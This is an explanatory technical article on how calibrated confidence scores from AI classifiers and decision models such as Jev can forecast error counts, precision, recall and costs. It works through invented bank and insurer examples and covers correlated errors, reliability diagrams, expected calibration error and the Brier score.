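# Forecasting the error rate of AI decisions from calibrated confidence scores, and what such scores say about a single case

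## Confidence scores, labels and the meaning of calibration

Organisations use AI systems to make small decisions, such as which department should get a customer's message, whether an insurance claim looks fraudulent, or whether a scan needs a radiologist's attention. One system may make thousands of these a day. Its operator usually learns which of them were wrong much later, and often never does. A fraud investigation takes weeks, and a message sent to the wrong department may just get a slow answer without anyone recording why.

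Many AI systems attach a number between 0 and 1 to each decision, meant as the probability that the decision is right. These numbers are calibrated when they match how often the decisions turn out right. With calibrated numbers, an operator can forecast how many decisions in a batch are wrong before anyone checks them, but can't tell which ones are wrong or be certain about any particular case. Both the forecast and its limits follow from the definition of calibration.

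### Streams, labels and errors

A stream is a sequence of decisions by one system, where nobody knows yet which decisions are right. The label of a case is its correct answer. A decision is right when it matches the label. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right and the error rate is the share that are wrong, so the two add up to 1.

An error rate is measured against a particular set of labels, so any problems with those labels also affect a forecast of that rate. In *Measure, Don't Guess*, an experiment by the cloud data company Snowflake, an AI model sorted complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau into seven categories, such as mortgage or debt collection. A decision counted as right if it matched the category on file, but nobody had independently checked those categories, and a complaint can fit more than one. The problem is worse where the categories themselves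 are contested. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested AI models on 18 labelling tasks, including recognising implicit hate speech and empathy, and they point out that trained human annotators disagree about such things.

### Where confidence scores come from

A confidence score is the probability that a system attaches to its own decision being right. Systems arrive at this number by different routes.

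The oldest way to get a confidence score is from a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In most modern classifiers, the last step is a function called softmax, which turns the model's raw scores for the classes into positive numbers that add up to 1. The classifier picks the class with the largest number, and practitioners almost always read that number as the probability that the pick is right. Softmax guarantees that the numbers have the form of probabilities, but it does not guarantee that they match actual frequencies.

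The simplest way to get a confidence score from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is to ask for one. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's models on hard exam questions, using a prompt that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Language models also compute a probability for each possible next fragment of text, but the companies that serve them rarely share these probabilities. None of the 19 language-model services in Ibrahim and Zaki's study returned usable ones, so they also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

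A percentage that a model writes down is generated text, like the rest of its output. Hume (2026) points out in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked* that a model's probability of producing the words "90% confident" does not establish a 90% probability of being right. Written percentages can still be useful, because developers can train models to give better ones. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, language models reason about a question, then give an answer with a numerical confidence, and the training aims to improve both.

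Decision models, the newest source of confidence scores, choose from fixed options and return a probability for each, without generating text. The startup TypeSafe AI released the first commercial one, Jev, in September 2026, and Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* lists Cloudflare, Amazon and OpenAI among the many companies that followed with the same basic design. A developer sends Jev material, such as a customer's message, and questions about it. TypeSafe AI's documentation, *Introduction*, lists three types of question: a choice from a list, a rating on a scale, and a statement to judge true or false. For the last type, Jev returns a single probability that the statement is true.

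For a choice, the decision is almost always the option with the highest probability. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which used Jev to replicate seven political science studies, found this in 99.987% of 517,039 answers. When 1,000 requests were repeated word for word, the choice was the same 98.0% of the time, and each option's probability moved by only 0.012 on average.

There is a trap in the vocabulary here. Jev's output includes a field named "confidence", and it is not the probability of being right. If a question has *k* options and the most probable one has probability *p*, the field contains

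(*kp* − 1) / (*k* − 1),

which is 0 when the probability is spread evenly over the options and 1 when all of it lies on one. Kumari (2026), in *What is Jev?*, gives the example of a complaint that the model marks as urgent, normal or low priority. If "urgent" gets a probability of 0.90, the confidence field reads 0.85. With only two options the same 0.90 would become 0.80. OpenAI's competing service, the Decisions API, also returns separate figures: in an example from TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), a message about a double charge goes to the billing department with a probability of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.93. (Jev's formula would give 0.93 for a question with four options, though OpenAI may compute its figure some other way.)

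For a fixed number of options, this rescaling is harmless if the scores are only used to rank cases, because a higher probability always gives a higher confidence. Some other formulas lack even this property. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares Jev with Laya, a small decision model whose "confidence" field is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over all the options. On a question with three options, probabilities of 0.52, 0.48 and 0 give an entropy-based confidence of about 0.37, while probabilities of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 give about 0.09. The second decision is more likely to be right according to the model's own probabilities, but its "confidence" is about a quarter of the first one's.

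The probability of the chosen option is the quantity to compare with observed frequencies, and "confidence score" is best kept as the name for that probability. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026), which tests Jev on patient records, likewise checks the returned probabilities and not the derived field.

### What calibration means

A weather forecaster's predictions are calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announces a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days for which she announces 20%, and so on along the whole scale. Checking this requires counting the wet days among all the days that received the same forecast, because a single day, wet or dry, cannot show whether a 70% forecast was right.

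Meteorologists use the term "forecast verification" for comparing past forecasts with what then happened, and the statistician Philip Dawid described calibration in essentially these terms in 1982. According to *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, papers of that period treated calibration as one way to grade a forecaster over many forecasts. Researchers linked calibration to safety and to catching individual mistakes only in the 2010s, with deep learning.

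For AI decisions, "it rained" becomes "the decision was right". The scores of a system are calibrated on a stream if

P(right | score = *s*) = *s*

for every score *s* that the system gives. The vertical bar means "given that". Of all the decisions in the stream with a score of 0.80, 80% are right; of those with a score of 0.95, 95% are right.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) notes that calibration describes many predictions taken together, so a calibrated model can still get any particular case wrong. Calibration also depends on which cases a system receives, so a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies those cases. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, imagines two companies that define spam the same way but receive different mail. For the same email and instructions, Jev returns the same probability to both companies, whatever else is in their inboxes,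 so its scores may be calibrated for one company and not for the other.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. Suppose one system reads handwritten postcodes, gets 98 of every 100 right, and attaches a score of 0.80 to each reading. It is very accurate, but its scores are far too low. Suppose another system guesses which part of a broken machine has failed, gets 40 of every 100 right, and attaches a score of 0.40 to each guess. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, so a user can correctly expect its guesses to be wrong more often than not, but few people would let it order spare parts on its own.

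The postcode reader is underconfident, which means its scores are lower than the share of its decisions that are right. Overconfidence is the reverse, and it seems to be more common in decision models. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found an average confidence of 88.1% when 79.5% of the answers were right. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found that Jev's average top probability was higher than its accuracy on 20 of 22 datasets. A system can be overconfident in one range of scores and underconfident in another.

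In everyday use, according to ICLR, overconfidence describes a person's attitude in one situation, but in the technical sense it means that scores are higher than the rate of correct decisions over many cases. One wrong decision with a score of 0.99 is therefore not enough to show overconfidence. If scores of 0.99 are calibrated, about one in every hundred such decisions will be wrong, and an operator who never saw an error among them would have reason to think the scores too low.

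### The probability of an answer and the probability of being right

Calibration has two definitions that are easy to confuse because both use the same numbers. The first concerns the probability that a given class is the true one. Molas uses this definition, under which about 70% of the emails that a model gives a spam probability of 0.7 should be spam. The second concerns the probability that the decision is right, whatever the decision was. Deep learning researchers usually use this second definition, which they call confidence calibration, and it is the one relevant to error rates.

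The confidence score can differ from the probability of the most probable answer when the software doesn't pick that answer. Say a model gives a blog comment a spam probability of 0.7. If the blog blocks everything above 0.5, it blocks the comment, and that decision has a probability of 0.7 of being right. The Understanding AI article describes using Jev to filter comments on a personal blog with a cutoff of roughly 0.8. If comments below that cutoff go through, the blog publishes this one, and that decision has a probability of only 0.3 of being right. The model's output is the same in both cases, but the confidence score differs because it depends on what the operator's software did with the output. Under either rule, the blog publishes a comment with a spam probability of 0.08, and the confidence score is 0.92.

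When a question has more than two options, calibration can be defined for every class or only for the decision. Calibration for every class requires the probability of each option to match how often that option is the true one. Calibration of the decision requires this only for the option the system chose, with all choices pooled together. This requirement is weaker because scores that are too high for messages sent to billing can cancel out scores that are too low for messages sent to shipping. It is enough for estimating the number of errors across all messages, but a manager who runs only the billing department needs scores that are calibrated for the messages sent there.

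### A stream of 1,000 decisions

A small invented stream makes the rest easier to follow. A bank's decision model sorts 1,000 customer messages into departments. It makes one choice for each message, and each choice carries a confidence score:

| Confidence score | Number of decisions |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 |
| 0.90 | 300 |
| 0.70 | 200 |

Real scores take many more than three values, but using more here would barely change the arithmetic and would make it harder to follow. The messages have gone out to the departments, but nobody at the bank has read any of them to check where they should have gone, so there are no labels.

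The bank wants to know how many of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, so that it can judge whether the system is good enough to keep and how many staff hours to set aside for messages that are passed from one department to another. It also wants to know which decisions are wrong, so that someone can redirect those messages before the customers have waited a week.

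## How individual scores add up to a forecast of errors

The bank can estimate how many of its 1,000 decisions are wrong, without anyone reading the messages, by adding up each decision's chance of error. A decision with a score of 0.99 has a 0.01 chance of being wrong, so the 500 decisions with that score should contain about 5 errors. The 300 decisions scored 0.90 should contain about 30, and the 200 scored 0.70 about 60. The total is about 95 errors, or an error rate of 9.5%.

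The argument behind this sum has three premises:

1. On past messages with known labels, the scores were calibrated.
2. The new stream resembles those messages, so that a given score still goes with the same share of right decisions.
3. The decisions are many, and their errors do not all share one cause.

The number of errors in the new stream is therefore close to the sum of (1 − score) over all its decisions.

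Past calibration and resemblance together imply that the scores are calibrated on the new stream, and this puts the centre of the forecast in the right place. The number of decisions and the variety of causes determine how far the actual count is likely to stray from that centre. (If the stream has changed, the centre itself can be wrong, and the scores may give no sign of it.)

### Deriving the sum

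Let *Wᵢ* be 1 if decision *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *sᵢ* be its score. If the scores are calibrated, a share 1 − *s* of the decisions with score *s* is wrong, so the gap between *Wᵢ* and 1 − *sᵢ* is zero on average. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, a rule known as the linearity of expectation. Therefore

E[ Σ*Wᵢ* − Σ(1 − *sᵢ*) ] = Σ E[ *Wᵢ* − (1 − *sᵢ*) ] = 0.

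The first sum is the true number of errors and the second is the forecast, so on average the forecast is neither too high nor too low. Linearity holds whether or not the errors depend on one another. Dividing the forecast by the number of decisions gives the average-confidence estimate of the error rate, which is one minus the mean score. The bank's mean score is 0.905, so its estimated error rate is 1 − 0.905 = 0.095.

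The derivation actually needs less than full calibration. The gaps only have to cancel over the whole stream, which is mean calibration. Suppose the bank later labels everything and finds this:

| Confidence score | Decisions | Forecast errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 30 | 45 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 60 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 95 | 95 |

The overall forecast is exactly right, although the scores are wrong at every level. Suppose the bank had accepted every decision with a score of at least 0.90 and sent the rest to a clerk. It would have expected 35 errors among the 800 accepted decisions but got 75, and the clerk would have found 20 errors instead of the expected 60. A forecast for decisions selected by their score needs calibration at each score level, because the selection can separate overestimates from the underestimates that cancel them in the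 overall forecast.

Researchers developing more elaborate ways to estimate accuracy without labels often used average confidence as a simple baseline, without working out when it should succeed. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) analysed the method in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*. They prove that when scores are calibrated, the expected score of a randomly drawn case equals the system's accuracy on the population the case came from. The mean score of a sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of that accuracy, meaning that it is right on average over many samples. They also prove that the estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true accuracy as the sample grows. For *n* independently drawn cases, the variance of the mean score is at most 1/(4*n*), so with 1,000 cases its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average)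 is at most 1.6 percentage points.

These theorems concern accuracy over a whole population of cases. The bank wants to know about a particular set of a thousand messages, and the number of errors in that set would vary by chance even if the bank knew the population's accuracy exactly.

### How far the count can stray

If the errors are independent, their number follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which is the distribution of the number of heads when you toss coins that may each have a different bias. Its variance is the sum of *sᵢ*(1 − *sᵢ*) over all the decisions. For the bank this is 4.95 + 27 + 42, or about 74, so the standard deviation is about 8.6 errors. The count should fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected 95 errors about 95% of the time, which gives a range of roughly 78 to 112.

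Kivimäki and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated data. They drew a set of scores, then randomly made each decision right or wrong with the probability its score indicated. This guaranteed that the scores were calibrated. In 10,000 trials at each of several batch sizes from 100 to 500, a batch's true accuracy fell inside the 95% interval about 95% of the time.

A second experiment used seven standard kinds of classifier, trained on simulated data and each recalibrated with 25,000 labelled cases. In the simpler of two set-ups, with new cases drawn from the same source in batches of 500, the average-confidence estimate differed from the batch's accuracy by an average of 1.0 percentage point for all seven classifiers, close to what chance alone would produce at this batch size. With the raw scores, the average difference was 3.9 points for the worst classifier. Across all the classifiers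 and several degrees of change in the mix of easy and hard cases, the estimate's error after recalibration was strongly correlated with the remaining calibration error (0.98 in one set-up and 0.99 in the other). In practice, then, a good forecast depends mostly on calibrating the scores well.

The simulated cases were independent, so these experiments could not test what happens to the intervals when errors cluster.

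### Errors that share a cause

Suppose 100 of the bank's messages with a score of 0.90 are about a new kind of card. Suppose the model sorts all of them using the same interpretation of one line in its instructions, and that interpretation has a 90% chance of being correct. The expected number of errors is still 10, but the actual number will be 0 if the interpretation is correct and 100 if it isn't, so it will never match the forecast of 10.

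Most shared causes are weaker than this. Correlation measures their strength on a scale where 0 means that two decisions go wrong independently and 1 means that they always go wrong together. If every pair of decisions has the same correlation *ρ*, and *σᵢ* is the square root of *sᵢ*(1 − *sᵢ*), the variance of the error count is

Σ*σᵢ*² + *ρ* Σ*σᵢσⱼ*,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different decisions. The first sum has 1,000 terms and the second has 999,000, which is why a tiny correlation matters so much. With *ρ* = 0.01, the bank's variance rises from about 74 to about 609 and its standard deviation from 8.6 to about 25. The forecast is still 95 errors, but the range is now roughly 47 to 143.

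A larger stream of decisions doesn't remove the uncertainty caused by correlated errors. With a million decisions in the same proportions, the standard deviation of the error rate would be about 0.03 percentage points if errors were independent. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.01, it would be 2.3 points, and adding more decisions wouldn't lower it.

Survey statisticians handle the same problem with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in a cluster. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give as much information. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to safety tests of AI models, where many prompts come from a few templates and responses to prompts from the same template are correlated. If all 1,000 of the bank's decisions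 had the same score, a correlation of 0.01 between every pair would reduce the effective sample size to about 91. With the bank's mixture of scores, the reduction is a little smaller. The range would widen by about as much if only similar messages were correlated, for example in ten groups of 100 with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group and none between groups.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) provides evidence that language models' errors cluster. It compares two standard errors for the average score of Anthropic's models on several tests, one that treats the questions as independent and one that allows for correlation between related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the second was 3.05 times as large as the first. On MGSM, which contains the same school mathematics problems in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large, and on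 the reading test RACE-H only 1.10 times. With ten versions of each problem, the MGSM figure implies a correlation of about 0.28 between errors on different versions of the same problem.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a forecast from confidence scores. Some passages are harder than others, and a model with good scores would give lower ones to all the questions about a hard passage. The forecast would then already include the extra errors on that passage. Its range widens because of the correlation that remains after the scores have accounted for difficulty, and Miller's comparison doesn't separate that from the correlation due to difficulty itself.

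Still, errors in a stream of AI decisions are unusually likely to share a cause. If twenty clerks sort the bank's mail, one may misunderstand the rule for disputed payments while the others get it right. A decision model applies the same weights and prompt to every message, so if it applies the rule wrongly, the error can affect every message the rule covers. Jev, for one, nearly always makes the same choice when it gets the same request again, so a mistake on one message is likely to recur on near copies.

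Banks face this difficulty in lending, where one recession can push many borrowers into default at once. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a staff paper of the European Banking Authority, proposes correcting the usual binomial test of predicted default probabilities for correlation between borrowers and over time. An operator of a decision model who has labels for several past batches can more simply compare how far the forecasts missed with how far they would be expected to miss if errors were independent. If forecasts for batches of 1,000 usually missed by about 25 errors when independence would imply about 9, the errors share causes (or the calibration drifts from batch to batch), and the operator should use the wider range. The operator cannot learn this from the scores alone, because the same scores are compatible with any amount of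 correlation between the errors.

### Precision, recall and F1 without labels

The total number of errors is often too crude a figure. Suppose an insurer's classifier reads 1,000 claims, gives each a probability of being fraudulent, and flags 100. The flagged claims have an average probability of 0.8 and the other 900 an average of 0.05. If the probabilities are calibrated, the expected counts are:

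| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 45 | 855 |

The classifier flagged 80 fraudulent claims (true positives) and 20 honest ones (false positives), and it let through 45 fraudulent claims (misses). Its expected accuracy is 93.5%. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is 80/100 = 0.80. Recall, the share of fraudulent claims that were flagged, is 80/125 = 0.64, so more than a third of the fraud gets through despite the high accuracy. The F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low, is 160/225, or about 0.71.

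Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, developed this into a method called confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), which treats each count in such a table as a random variable. If outcomes are independent, the number of true positives follows a Poisson binomial distribution whose parameters are the probabilities of the flagged cases, and the number of misses follows another, based on the unflagged cases. To find the distribution of recall, the algorithm calculates recall for every possible pair of these two counts and adds up the probabilities of the pairs that give the same value. This distribution provides an interval as well as a single estimate. If every flagged claim had a probability of exactly 0.8 and every other claim exactly 0.05, the insurer's recall would have a 95% range of roughly 0.57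 to 0.71.

Their main theorem extends the earlier result on accuracy. It assumes perfect calibration and a decision rule that always treats equal scores alike, as a fixed cutoff does. Then the mean predicted probability among flagged cases is an unbiased and consistent estimate of the share of those cases that are truly positive, and the same holds for unflagged cases.

The denominators of recall and F1 are uncertain, and the expected value of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the expected values, so the calculation above, 80/125, is an approximation. Kivimäki and colleagues prove that its error shrinks as the batch grows. In 10,000 simulated trials at each batch size, the mean error was already below 0.001 at 100 cases. They recommend the full distribution for small batches and the approximation from about 500 cases upward, if the user doesn't need an interval.

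They also tried the method on eight real tabular datasets, including health and income records. For each, they trained a classifier with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, and drew 1,000 batches of 500 cases. On test data from the same source as the training data, they report average errors between 0.01 and 0.41 percentage points for accuracy, and of at most 2.0 points for precision, recall and F1. They call these mean absolute errors, but the figures are too small for that, since an accuracy of 94% varies by about one point in a batch of 500 cases through chance alone. The figures make more sense as averages in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. If so, they show that the method had little bias on these data, as the theorem predicts, but not how close the estimate was for a typical batch. On data from a different source, the accuracy estimate for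 one dataset was off by 31.6 points.

The diabetes dataset shows why the additional figures are useful. The classifier was right 87.7% of the time, but only 12.7% of the people had the condition, so always answering "no" would have been almost as accurate. The classifier's recall was 12.3%, meaning it missed nearly nine in ten people who had the condition. An operator with only the average-confidence estimate would have forecast the accuracy correctly but not known about these misses.

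Recall also depends heavily on the lowest scores, where small errors in calibration are easy to overlook. If the insurer's unflagged claims were fraudulent 8% of the time rather than 5%, there would be 72 misses. Accuracy would fall only from 93.5% to 90.8%, but recall would fall from 0.64 to 0.53. This may be why, in the experiments on real data, a classifier's overall calibration error correlated strongly with the errors in its estimated accuracy (0.96) and precision (0.98) but only weakly with the error in its estimated recall (0.20).

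With more than two classes, calibrating all the decisions together can leave individual classes poorly calibrated. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, found that matching the average score to overall accuracy left classifiers overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones. They fitted a separate correction for each predicted class and tested it on three image tasks, including skin lesion classification, under 197 kinds of change in the images. The average error in estimating accuracy fell only slightly, from 6.64 to 5.81 percentage points, while the error in estimating F1, calculated class by class, fell from 21.25 to 13.95 points. The F1 error is still large, though the test was hard because the new images differed from those used for calibration.

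### From errors to costs

If every misrouted message costs the bank £4 of staff time, 95 expected errors cost £380. If the cost varies and an error on decision *i* costs *cᵢ*, the expected total is

Σ *cᵢ*(1 − *sᵢ*).

Linearity of expectation still holds when errors are weighted by cost, and different kinds of error can have different costs. If the insurer pays £50 to investigate an honest claim and loses £2,000 on each fraud it misses, its 20 false positives cost £1,000 and its 45 misses cost £90,000. Almost all of the £91,000 total comes from errors that nobody at the insurer will notice.

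ICLR's blog post derives the general rule. A case's expected loss is the sum of the loss under each outcome times the probability of that outcome, and the forecast is the average expected loss over all cases. In the post's example, a lender must decide how high a predicted risk of default to tolerate. With calibrated predictions, the lender can estimate the profit at each possible cutoff and choose nearly the best one without data on actual defaults. Miscalibrated predictions lead it to turn away profitable customers when the predicted risks are too high, or to lend to people who will cost it money when they are too low.

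A second model, trained to predict where the first one will do badly, can sometimes improve on such an estimate. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, studied when this is possible for yes/no predictions and certain standard losses, such as the squared difference between the predicted probability *p* and the outcome (1 or 0). The first model's own estimate of that loss is *p*(1 − *p*). They prove that a second model that sees only *p* can beat this estimate only if *p* is miscalibrated. If the second model also sees the input, it can do so only if calibration fails within some identifiable group of cases. A better forecast of the loss therefore reveals a repairable flaw in the original probabilities. A second model with information that the first lacked, such as a patient's medical history, may well reveal such a flaw.

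The converse doesn't hold, because a model's loss can be perfectly predictable even when its probabilities are far from calibrated. For example, a model that gives every case a probability of one half has a squared loss of exactly one quarter on each, whatever the outcomes are.

### Calibration on a finite set

So far calibration has been a statement about probabilities. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines it directly for a finite set of cases. Predictions *p*₁, …, *p_d* are calibrated on a set of *d* events if

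Σ*pᵢ* = Σ*yᵢ*,

where *yᵢ* is 1 if event *i* happens and 0 if it doesn't. In other words, the predictions add up to the number of events that actually occur. If "decision *i* is right" is the event, the bank's scores are calibrated on its stream exactly when 905 of the 1,000 decisions are right. They would be equally calibrated whichever 905 those were. Höltgen argues that predicting how many events will occur, without predicting which, is the purpose of having probabilities in the first place.

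Under this definition, mean calibration is calibration on the stream as a whole, and the usual kind is calibration on each set of cases with the same score. The definition needs no repeated trials, so it makes sense even if every score in the stream is different. But it makes the forecast nearly a tautology, since "the scores are calibrated on this stream" now means "the forecast for this stream is correct". A useful forecast therefore needs reasons to expect, before the labels arrive, that the equation will hold at least approximately. For the 100 messages about the new card, the scores of 0.90 correctly reflect the chance that the model's reading is right, but they will never satisfy Höltgen's equation on that set of messages.

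An operator can treat all errors alike when forecasting how many there will be, but not when forecasting how much harm they will do. For the second forecast, Höltgen requires the predictions to be calibrated on each set of cases with equal stakes. The sum of the expected utilities then equals the total utility that the person actually receives, where utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to that person.

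Suppose 50 of the bank's messages report stolen cards. Misrouting one of these costs £400, and misrouting any other message costs £4. The scores imply 5 errors among the stolen-card reports and 90 among the rest, for an expected cost of £2,360. Suppose the bank then finds 15 errors among the reports and 80 among the rest. The total matches the forecast of 95 errors, but the cost is £6,320. This can happen even if the scores are calibrated at every level, because stolen-card reports can be misrouted more often than other messages with the same score.

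Höltgen's example is someone who decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day has a utility of −1, getting wet without it −3, and the other two outcomes 0. Taking the umbrella is therefore better whenever the predicted chance of rain is above 0.25. To predict the total utility of following this rule, the person needs forecasts that are calibrated on the days when the predicted chance is above 0.25 and, separately, on the days when it is below. Forecasts calibrated at every level meet this requirement for any cutoff, so people who assign different utilities to getting wet can all use the same forecasts. This works because the utilities are the same every day. If umbrellas were useless in high wind, the forecasts would also have to be calibrated on windy days.

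Höltgen shows that approximate calibration still gives an approximately correct total, and that cases with roughly equal stakes can share a group. But correctly forecasting the total utility of every possible combination of daily decisions would require calibration on every possible subset of days, including single days. Only forecasts of 0 and 1 that are always right could meet that requirement.

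### The labels behind the forecast

The method can look circular because it is supposed to forecast errors without labels but relies on calibration. As noted in ICLR's post, calibrating a model and checking its calibration both require labels.

However, the bank uses labelled messages from the past to draw a conclusion about unlabelled messages in the present, so its argument is inductive. It can fail, as any inference from past to future can, but it isn't circular. Höltgen supports the step with a result about samples. Among all samples of size *d* that one could draw from a large population of predictions, the share whose average gap between prediction and outcome exceeds the population's by *ε* or more is at most exp(−*dε*²/2). The same bound applies to samples whose gap falls short of the population's by that much. If the predictions in the population are too high by 0.2 on average, then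 at most about 10% of samples of 200 would show a gap below 0.05, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500. A reasonably large sample of labelled cases will therefore rarely make badly calibrated scores look good, provided that the sample and the new stream can both be treated as unbiased draws from the same population.

The labelled sample also adds some uncertainty, which Kivimäki and colleagues leave out of their intervals. Suppose the bank adjusted its scores using 500 labelled messages with the same mix of scores as the new stream. Even if errors were independent, chance would shift the measured accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points, or 12 errors per thousand. Combining this with the 8.6 from the new stream gives a standard deviation of about 15, which widens the range from 78–112 to roughly 66–124.

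If the bank has labels from the past, it could also skip the scores and assume that the old error rate still applies, but that works only while the mix of easy and hard messages stays the same. Suppose that next month only 300 messages score 0.99, another 300 score 0.90, and 400 score 0.70. The old rate would still give 95 errors, but the scores give 3 + 30 + 120 = 153. Kivimäki and colleagues simulated such a change by gradually replacing high-scoring cases with lower-scoring ones, keeping the scores calibrated, until accuracy had fallen from 89.7% to 83.8%. The average-confidence estimate tracked the decline, while assuming a constant error rate increasingly underestimated the errors.

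## Measuring calibration

Suppose the bank checks the calibration of its scores by drawing 1,000 of last month's messages at random and having staff record where each one should have gone. By luck, the scores have the same mix as in the new stream:

| Confidence score | Labelled decisions | Share right | Score minus share right | Errors forecast | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 5 | 20 |
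| 0.90 | 300 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 30 | 36 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 60 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.894 | 0.011 | 95 | 106 |

A forecast based on the scores would have been 95 errors, and the staff found 106. That is a fairly small miss overall, but the decisions with the highest score had four times as many errors as expected.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot, is a graph of such a table. To draw one, you group the labelled decisions by score and calculate the mean score and the share of correct decisions in each group. You then plot each group as a point, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated system lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The bank's points at 0.99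 and 0.90 are below the diagonal, and its point at 0.70 is above it.

Most systems return many different scores, so each group covers a range of scores, called a bin. Bins can have equal widths or contain equal numbers of decisions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that the plot's appearance depends on this choice, and that people with very different predicted risks can land in the same bin. A smooth curve fitted to the individual outcomes avoids bins, but its shape depends on the smoothing method. Van Calster and colleagues still regard plots with confidence intervals as the main tool for assessing calibration, because a model can overestimate risk in one range and underestimate it in another, which a single summary number doesn't show.

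For the bank, the 95% interval for the share of right decisions at a score of 0.99 runs from about 0.94 to 0.97. The whole interval is below the score, so overconfidence at that level is well established. The intervals at the other two levels are 0.84 to 0.91 and 0.69 to 0.80. Each contains its score, so the differences between the scores and the shares of right decisions at those levels could be due to chance.

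### Expected calibration error and its bound on the forecast

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ *wₖ* |*aₖ* − *cₖ*|,

where *wₖ* is the share of all decisions that fall in group *k*, *aₖ* is the share of that group's decisions that are right, and *cₖ* is the group's mean score. For the bank this is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.031.

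If the gaps keep their signs, the result is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.011, because the underconfidence at 0.70 cancels part of the overconfidence higher up. This signed gap is exactly the forecast's error. The forecast error rate is 1 − Σ*wₖcₖ* and the actual one is 1 − Σ*wₖaₖ*, so

|forecast − actual| = |Σ *wₖ*(*aₖ* − *cₖ*)| ≤ Σ *wₖ* |*aₖ* − *cₖ*| = ECE.

The middle inequality is the triangle inequality: the absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values. The connection is easy to see in *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026), which sets up ECE by subtracting the score from 1 for a right decision or from 0 for a wrong one, averaging the differences within each bin, and only then taking absolute values.

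The forecast error equals ECE when all the nonzero gaps have the same sign, because then none of them cancel. This happens when a system is overconfident at every level. In the earlier example, the gaps cancel completely, so the forecast of 95 errors is exactly right even though the ECE is 0.08.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibration error splits exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. For the bank, the overconfident part is 0.021 and the underconfident part is 0.010. Their sum is the ECE of 0.031, and their difference is the forecast error of 0.011. Reporting both parts takes no extra work and shows an operator whether the forecast is too high or too low.

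The bound also holds if the bank selects only some score levels, as long as it includes every decision at those levels. If the bank accepts everything with a score of at least 0.90, it expects 35 errors among the accepted decisions and gets 56. The difference of 21 is larger than the overall difference of 11, but still below the ECE bound of 31 per thousand. The bound applies only to the decisions on which the bank measured ECE. A forecast for new decisions can miss by more, through chance or because the stream of decisions has changed.

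### The Brier score

It is easy to lower ECE without making the scores more useful. If the bank replaced every score with the overall accuracy, 0.894, ECE would fall to zero on this sample, but the bank could no longer use the scores to choose which messages to check first.

The Brier score penalises this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better. With a confidence score of 0.99, a right decision adds only 0.0001 to the sum of squared differences, and a wrong one adds 0.9801. The bank's sum is 89.45, which gives a Brier score of about 0.0895. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that reporting anything other than the correct probabilities makes it worse on average.

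When every decision in a group has the same score, the Brier score splits exactly into three terms:

Σ *wₖ*(*cₖ* − *aₖ*)² − Σ *wₖ*(*aₖ* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*),

where *a* is the overall accuracy. These are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. On the bank's sample they come to 0.0011 − 0.0064 + 0.0948 = 0.0895.

Reliability measures calibration, and despite its name, lower is better. It is like ECE but with squared gaps. Its square root, here 0.033, is also an upper limit on the forecast's error, but never a tighter one than ECE. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups, and so how well the scores separate cases. Uncertainty depends only on how often the system is right.

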